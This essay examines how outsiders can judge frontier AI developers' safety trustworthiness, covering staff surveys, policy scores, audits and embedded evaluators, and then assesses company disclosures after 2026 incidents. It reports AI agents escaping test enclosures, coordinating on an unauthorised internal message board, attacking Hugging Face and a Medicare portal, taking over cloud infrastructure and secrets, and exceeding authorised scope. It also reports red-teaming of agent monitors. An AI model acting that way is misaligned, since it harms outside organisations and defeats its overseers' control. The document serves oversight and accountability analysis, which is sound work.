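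Many more employees say nothing, and they may be satisfied, busy, frightened, bound by confidentiality or unaware of the problem. Their silence is reassuring only about problems they would have noticed and could have mentioned safely. The people who run a developer's safety tests would know at once if it secretly stopped running them, but perhaps only two or three people would know if an executive softened a summary of the results for the board.

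In the summer of 2026, staff at several developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak and colleagues say 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, which is too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees at the time, they made up about 8% of its staff, whereas about 95% had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. But the 2023 letter also protected employees' shares, and many people probably felt pressure to sign it. The 92% who didn't sign the 2026 letter didn't necessarily oppose slowing down, because some may never have seen it or may have worried about their careers.

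After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. Their support makes it harder to claim that the signatories were at odds with management. It also made signing less risky, so later signatures would be weaker evidence of an employee's courage than earlier ones. Because the letter asked for an international effort, an employee could sign it, and a chief executive could endorse it, while the company went on as fast as before. The letter is evidence of what many employees want the world to do, but it doesn't show how their employer will act without such an effort.

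### Asking everyone

Other hazardous industries survey their workers about safety climate, so they don't have to rely on whoever decides to speak. Safety climate is what people in an organisation believe it really expects and rewards when safety conflicts with other goals. The psychologist Dov Zohar published an early questionnaire for factory workers in 1980. These surveys typically ask how far people agree with statements such as "my supervisor would stop a job to fix a hazard". Researchers average the answers by team or site and check whether people in the same team give similar answers, because if they don't, the average may not describe a shared view.

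A 2009 meta-analysis of 90 studies by Michael Christian and colleagues found that groups with better safety climates had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. For one person's view of the climate, the correlation was only about −0.14. This is a reason to survey whole teams instead of relying on one well-placed employee, however honest.

The direction of causation is less clear. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in 2010 that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have just seen an accident naturally think worse of their employer. OpenAI's scores would probably have fallen after the Hugging Face attack even if its safeguards had improved. Beus and colleagues also found that the most reliable predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety, which a developer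 could ask its own staff.

Most of these studies concern common injuries, such as falls and burns, which may have little to do with rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. The panel surveyed workers at all five of BP's American refineries about explosion risks and published the results. An AI developer would need to ask employees about dangerous models, not just whether they feel safe at work.

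No frontier developer appears to publish a safety-climate survey of its staff. If one did, outsiders would need to know who ran it, how many people answered, and how the safety team's answers compared with everyone else's. They would also want answers from people who had recently left, since the average can improve simply because doubters leave. It would be especially useful to ask employees whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year, and why.

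## What do outside scores and audits of AI companies measure?

Without staff surveys, outsiders can turn to several organisations that grade or inspect AI developers. Some read only a company's published policies. Others also use news reports and questionnaires, and a few have sent people to work inside companies. A company with good documents and bad practice is the hardest for any of them to judge, because its documents look just like those of a company that does what it promises.

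### Grading the policy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a good framework sets the greatest risk the company will accept, defines measurable warning signs, and specifies which safeguards must be in place when a sign appears. It also commits the company to pausing if those safeguards aren't ready.

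Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic takes a third of the precautions it should. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth doesn't explain many of the gaps.

Some of the widest gaps concern who inside a company can block a decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Most frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing. A company that says it may consider a pause and then doesn't pause hasn't broken a promise. The scores therefore partly measure how easily an outsider could tell if a company broke its word, which is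 useful to know, but they can't show whether it has.

Raters base each score on quotations from the company's framework, so they have to judge even its culture by what it has written about itself. Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and no secret agreements to discourage former employees from raising safety concerns. Suppose a rater gives three parts of culture equal weight and awards 50% for whether leaders stress safety, 10% for whether staff learn how to handle risks, and 90% for whether people can speak up. These invented marks would average to a culture score of 50%.

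Anthropic would get the same 50% for this policy in two very different cases. In one, an engineer uses the anonymous channel and the company delays a launch. In the other, managers work out who complained and pass her over for promotion, and her colleagues learn to keep quiet. A company that has never written anything about it would get zero, even if its engineers often stopped launches.

The score can still show that a company has made no promise to protect people who speak up, or that it has deleted one. But this would hardly affect the company's total. The best scores in the four areas the study covers average 54%, the same as the overall ceiling, so the areas seem to count about equally. If the six parts of the governance area also count equally, a company that went from no marks to full marks on culture, one of those parts, would add only about four percentage points to its total.

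Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap for eleven months, and the disclosure led it to revise an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. Anyone grading the policy during those months would have given it the same marks whether or not the filters worked. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the failure, but outsiders learned about it only because the company found it first.

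California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law also gives companies a small reason to write vaguely, since a vague promise is harder to violate.

### Grading the company

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that cover far more than policies, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies 34 questions. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

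| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | no |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | no |
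| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | no |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | no |

The letter grades are imprecise. The institute rounds down, so Anthropic just missed a B- (2.7), and OpenAI fell 0.02 short of keeping the C+ it had in the previous edition. If all seven reviewers' grades counted equally, a single reviewer could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by marking it a third of a letter higher in every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too large for this imprecision to matter.

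The overall grade also measures things other than trustworthiness. A company can gain marks for watermarking its images or protecting users' privacy, which may be good for the public but is little evidence of whether it would keep an expensive safety promise. It can also gain marks for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against racing to superintelligence. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so a company might lose marks for disagreeing with it about policy. Outside reviewers reduce this problem, but the institute still chose the indicators.

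Even so, the index can capture some things that a policy score would miss. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

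The reviewers could only use public information and what companies chose to tell them. In this edition, OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it had run a broad set of tests and used varied outside testers. That same month, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The index had rightly advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely, but the ranking gave outsiders no reason to expect trouble at OpenAI first.

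The survey has a similar weakness. A company can describe its whistleblowing policy accurately and leave out how badly managers treat people who use it. Refusing to answer may be more revealing, though a company might refuse because it distrusts the institute. Both Z.ai, which answered, and xAI, which didn't, failed on governance.

### What would a proper audit involve?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it, and little time. A company can therefore truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if they had only a few days and couldn't see how the model was trained.

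*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a fuller kind of inspection. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information, including governance records, how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release and because a good test doesn't help if managers ignore the result.

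The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as the next step for the leading developers, they see more and examine how the company makes decisions. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level, so for now even a good audit will be better at finding carelessness than careful deception.

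Auditors may also go easy on companies that pay them or could replace them. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It also asks for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A public body would oversee auditors, as one has for the auditors of listed American companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

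Who pays an auditor can greatly affect how truthfully the auditor reports. In a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared pollution auditors chosen and paid by the factories with auditors the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the assigned auditors' measurements. The factories' own auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was really above it. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI audits require far more judgement than measuring smoke, so an auditor has more room to be lenient without falsifying anything.

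Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that might do this auditing, so they have an interest in demand for it. But they also argue for accreditation and for a body that could punish bad auditors, which would make their own work harder.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, tools and systems. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work as embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

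Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, still needs permission to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

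According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared METR's access to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. A bank, however, can't choose its inspectors or send them away. Even so, Wells Fargo had federal examiners on site throughout its sales scandal, and their agency admitted in 2017 that they had known about hundreds of whistleblower complaints in 2010 and hadn't properly followed them up. Access gives an evaluator the chance to find a problem, but someone still has to pursue it and have the power to make the company act.

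METR is better protected from financial pressure than most auditors. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that developers have given it access to and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so losing one developer's goodwill wouldn't bankrupt it. But it can't study a company's internal systems if the company refuses it access. The field is also small, and METR began as part of the research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

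Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to give outside evaluators access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't define the word. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for independent evaluation, but nobody can enforce it. A company's own overseers could also commission an audit. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't.

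### What have insiders found?

METR had already worked inside several developers before October, and some of its results were unwelcome. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found a number of new weaknesses. In both cases, the testers found defects that nobody could have found by reading a safety framework. Their results can't be used to rank the two companies' monitoring, because the systems differ and the testers didn't try everything.

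METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without authorisation, but that they couldn't yet make these deployments hard to shut down. METR published the report in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The report identified a relevant danger inside the companies while public evidence was still limited, though it didn't predict that attack.

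Inside access also lets evaluators challenge a company's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic then drafted changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. If Anthropic had corrected the report privately, outsiders might never have learned that the first version was inadequate.

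On 5 November, after eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the newest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive with AI help as without it. METR treated these ratings as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and because speeding up one employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The employees may have been sincere, but someone who relied on their ratings would have formed a very different impression from someone who had seen the data.

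The finding also gives outsiders something to compare with Anthropic's promises. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This is her interpretation of her colleagues' report, not a finding that Anthropic broke a rule. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said the company will publish its own account of where it stands against the policy, and it will have to explain any disagreement with Cotra.

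Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate remains secret. METR said Anthropic had removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

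That argument is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could use it too. Here the published conclusion was alarming, so Anthropic probably didn't use the cuts to make the report reassuring. McCandlish says this project was separate from the embedded evaluators, but the same problem could arise with them, because facts about how a model works can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of its danger.

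### Would anyone have caught it?

How well each method works depends on what the company is doing wrong. The table covers five ways a developer with a good framework might fall short of it.

| What goes wrong | A policy score | The AI Safety Index | Evaluators inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deletes a promise from its framework | Would catch it at the next scoring | Would catch it | Would catch it |
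| Managers punish people who raise concerns | Would miss it | Would catch it if someone went public | Might catch it if staff talked freely |
| A safeguard stops working and nobody notices | Would miss it | Would miss it until the company disclosed it | Might catch it by testing the safeguard |
| An executive softens test results for the board | Would miss it | Would miss it without a leak | Might catch it by reading both versions |
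| Executives hide results from the evaluators too | Would miss it | Would miss it without a leak | Would probably miss it |

Evaluators inside the company provide the best evidence about its practice, but a clean report from them would still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose, using invented figures, that they give clean reports to 90% of companies with good practice and 40% of those with bad practice, and critical reports to the rest. If a company is equally likely to have good or bad practice, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and raises the probability of good practice to about 69%. A critical report has a ratio of one to six and lowers it to about 14%. A high policy score is weaker evidence than either report if 50% of companies with good practice and 40% of those with bad practice get one, because it raises the probability from 50% to only 56%. On any similar figures, a critical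 report from inside deserves much more attention than a clean one or a high policy score.

A developer's decision to let in outside evaluators is also evidence that it can be trusted on safety, just as a car dealer's agreement to an inspection is evidence about the car. The evidence is stronger when the evaluators can publish their findings without the developer's permission.

Much of what evaluators could find depends on what employees tell them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators too, and the three researchers it dismissed asked it to keep that promise. But their dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

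## How would one assess the developers' conduct in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that four frontier developers were training or testing entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents of their own. There is no sign that anyone at these companies wanted this to happen, so asking whether their staff mean well won't tell us much about which company to trust. An outsider can instead ask six questions about what each company did:

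- What had it undertaken to do?
- What are we comparing it with?
- What happened, and when did the company know?
- Who told the public, and under what pressure?
- What did the company give up to correct the fault?
- Did the fault come back?

### The undertaking and the comparison

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting and investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them to outsiders. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that OpenAI also assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

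The four developers word their promises differently, so we need a common standard to compare them. A modest one would require a developer to keep its agents inside the test environment and, if one gets out, to notice, promptly tell the owner of the affected system, tell the public the truth, and fix the cause. We need to judge each of these tasks separately.

OpenAI wants to be compared with its rivals. After Bonta sued, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that every major developer had found, The Vanguard USA reports. He has a point about containment, since agents from at least four companies escaped. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

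It is fairer to compare what each company did once it knew of an incident than to count incidents, because a company that searches harder will find more. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered is no better off because other developers' agents do the same, so a government writing rules should hold all four companies to the common standard.

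### What happened, and when?

| Event | When the company found out | When the public found out | Who disclosed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 9–13 July | Saw early signs in late May; identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two-week training pause; wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | Late September; OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Australia's prime minister | Apology; promise of immediate notice; review of older tests |
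| OpenAI: an outside chatbot, 20 September | Within minutes, California alleges | Late September | OpenAI | 11-day training pause |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | Halted some evaluations; paused some training environments |
| Meta: outside systems, date unclear | Unclear | August | Meta | Unclear |
| Google: three companies, May | Unclear | September | The press, then Google | Unclear |

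"Unclear" in the table means that an important part of the assessment is missing, and it doesn't count against a company. For example, if a company announced an old intrusion on a Friday, we can't judge whether it acted quickly without knowing whether it found the intrusion that Monday or had known since the spring.

We know the most about OpenAI partly because other people forced the release of the dates. The Medicare timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament at a senator's request, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The other developers' records may look better only because fewer people have been able to examine them.

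### Three chances to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and saw agents going online where the company had forbidden it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

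On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the internal software service they had been using as a message board. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed what it had found and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. As with the O-rings, one group knew something that the people deciding whether to continue did not.

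OpenAI also already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but it didn't run them on these evaluations, where they would probably have helped. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A charitable reader can say that OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, which requires removing some safeguards, and that it had tested the enclosure. The agents escaped through software flaws nobody had known about. A sceptic would answer that removing safeguards from a model skilled at hacking is a reason to watch it more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. We don't know whether OpenAI had left these evaluations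 out of its monitoring to save money or because it thought other work was riskier. Either way, OpenAI failed to contain the agents and failed to notice their escape, and the sceptic seems right that the second failure was easier to avoid.

We know about most of these warnings because OpenAI published them. That counts in its favour, since a company would prefer to leave out a fact like the missed alert of 27 June. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, not one or two, as previously thought, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

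OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period includes most of the agents' actions but little of what the staff did. It excludes the staff's decisions in May and June and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice that it had attacked another company. Outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of those decisions and that week.

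### Who disclosed, and under what pressure?

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that its agents had been moving through its internal systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI publicly admitted its role a day later.

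OpenAI took only one day to admit its role, but that speed is only weak evidence of what it would do with a secret that was safer to keep. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. A company that wanted to hide its role would probably have expected them to trace the attack.

The Medicare case is more informative because nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about it. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. It emailed an address the agency had set up for security tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

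The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still thought OpenAI had taken far too long.

OpenAI has some excuses. It was searching an enormous number of runs and presumably had to work out which suspicious ones were real. Its email described the security hole and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Its public silence after 10 September is easier to defend than the four weeks before it, because announcing a hole in a government website before anyone has closed it can invite attackers. In the tabled messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

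None of this explains why OpenAI couldn't have sent a short warning in August. A sceptic might also point out that on 16 September, while Australians still knew nothing about the intrusion, OpenAI released a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*). Albanese announced the intrusion about a week later.

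OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the intrusion and for how the company had responded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would immediately notify affected parties in future, said it was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, and supported making such reports mandatory.

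Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, complained that these commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had published its apology and some planned changes a week before the hearing. But by then the prime minister had exposed the intrusion. Kwon may have been entirely sincere, but nearly any company would apologise in his position. His apology is therefore worth much less to an outsider than his promise of immediate notice, which people can check the next time an agent gets out.

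OpenAI owned up within a day when the victim had already gone public, but took at least four weeks when the victim knew nothing. We would expect this from a company that confesses quickly only when someone else is about to find out, but also from an honest company that treated a major attack as an emergency and a minor intrusion as one item on a long list. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It could help to settle the matter by publishing the dates on which it found each incident and told the affected organisation, so that outsiders could see whether the delay in telling Medicare was an exception.

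Anthropic announced its first three intrusions itself, on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Charitably, Anthropic volunteered something embarrassing while people were angry at a competitor. Less charitably, it spoke up nine days after OpenAI's admission, when every developer had reason to review its old tests and expect questions about them, and when another admission would attract less blame. Whether Anthropic acted promptly depends on when its staff first knew about the intrusions.

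Google did worse than OpenAI on public disclosure, because it confirmed its May incident only in September, after a press report. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If Google warned those companies in May, it met its most urgent duty and was late only in telling the public. If they also learned about it in September, Google's conduct was worse than OpenAI's in the Medicare case.

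Meta said in August that its models had also got into real systems during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar disclosures, which made it less embarrassing for Meta to admit this and riskier to stay silent.

### What did the corrections cost?

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, moved staff to security work, and began monitoring many more of its tests. It said these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a figure. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026).

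The pause was a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, and OpenAI seems to have begun it before the worst of the legal pressure. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena only in the week after OpenAI announced the pause. However, OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop. According to Axios, its agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. Even a company that cared nothing for outsiders would want to remove such agents from its network before carrying on.

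OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after an agent in training escaped and reached an outside chatbot. The harm was slight this time, but OpenAI still stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It used the time to have teams of agents attack its defences. They found ways to escape and reach the internet, and the company said it then closed them (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That is a good way to use a pause. A sceptic would say that 11 days is short for a second failure, and that outsiders had to take the repairs largely on trust. OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had restarted on 1 October. METR and Redwood, which had found other weaknesses in its monitoring earlier in the year, said they hadn't verified the fixes for those.

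The best evidence in OpenAI's favour may be its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales by doing so, and outsiders couldn't have demanded the decision because they hadn't seen the tests.

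Shelving the model also has a less flattering explanation. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the fault was partly commercial. Releasing the model days after the Australian news would also have been legally reckless, and a shelved model can still be released later. I think the charitable reading is stronger here than for the pauses, but a case in which safety conflicted with sales would be much more convincing.

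Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On a charitable reading, it gave up training time and useful information about its models until it could test them safely. A sceptic would say that a company can pause its riskiest environments while most training continues, and that halting evaluations also removes a chance of further embarrassment. We can't say whether Anthropic or OpenAI gave up more without knowing how much of Anthropic's training stopped and whether any launch was delayed as a result.

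### Did it happen again?

The September escape at OpenAI came after the company had announced stronger isolation and monitoring, so it is a fair test of those measures.

OpenAI became much faster at detecting incidents. One of its agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, but the investigation that uncovered the whole problem did not begin until an alert on 19 July, 54 days later. In September, by California's account, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes.

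OpenAI may have done less well at stopping the September run. In August, it had said that when staff receive one of its most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, either OpenAI's system didn't treat an escape onto the internet as one of the most severe alerts, or staff missed a deadline the company had announced about a month earlier. No court has tested the allegation, but investigators should be able to settle it from the alert logs without asking whether the staff cared.

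California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of these were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. OpenAI may still have been checking others, or protecting organisations that hadn't finished their repairs. But it had promised in September to disclose incidents even when it wasn't sure they were significant, so it should explain why it hadn't disclosed the rest.

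The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Both claims come from parties to a lawsuit, so an outsider should wait for the documents before judging them.

According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September. Anthropic's continued reporting counts in its favor. The incident counts against the company's repairs only if the intrusion happened after they were made.

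A developer can also change its rules between incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. Anyone who plans to check OpenAI's future conduct should keep a dated copy of the old version. Revising an account of an incident isn't suspicious in itself. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, observes that OpenAI corrected its story of the Hugging Face attack several times, and argues that changing it silently would have been the failure.

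### Turning the evidence into odds

Likelihood ratios can show how much each piece of evidence should change our confidence that a developer is trustworthy on the task in question. The figures below are all invented and start from even odds.

Suppose we learn that a developer's safety staff are sincere. If this is true of 99% of trustworthy developers and 90% of untrustworthy ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and the probability that the developer is trustworthy rises from 50% to about 52%. If the developer instead makes a sacrifice to keep a promise before anyone outside has asked about it, and 60% of trustworthy developers would do so but only 15% of untrustworthy ones, the ratio is 4, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. Nothing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta did in these incidents is clearly evidence this strong. The shelved release comes closest, but it didn't clearly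 fulfill a promise, and it came during a scandal.

For the narrower task of reporting incidents truthfully and promptly, a charitable and a sceptical reader might score OpenAI like this:

| Evidence | Charitable ratio | Sceptical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted the Hugging Face attack within a day, then published its own missed warnings | 2 | 1.2 |
| Took at least 29 days to tell Australia | 2/3 | 1/4 |
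| Told investigators of more than 80 incidents and the public of 27 (alleged) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Product of the ratios | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| Probability that OpenAI is trustworthy on this task | 57% | 13% |

The two readers are still far apart, but they can now see where they disagree. They differ most over the Australian delay, and the dates of OpenAI's other notifications could help resolve that disagreement. Even the charitable reader ends up only slightly above 50%.

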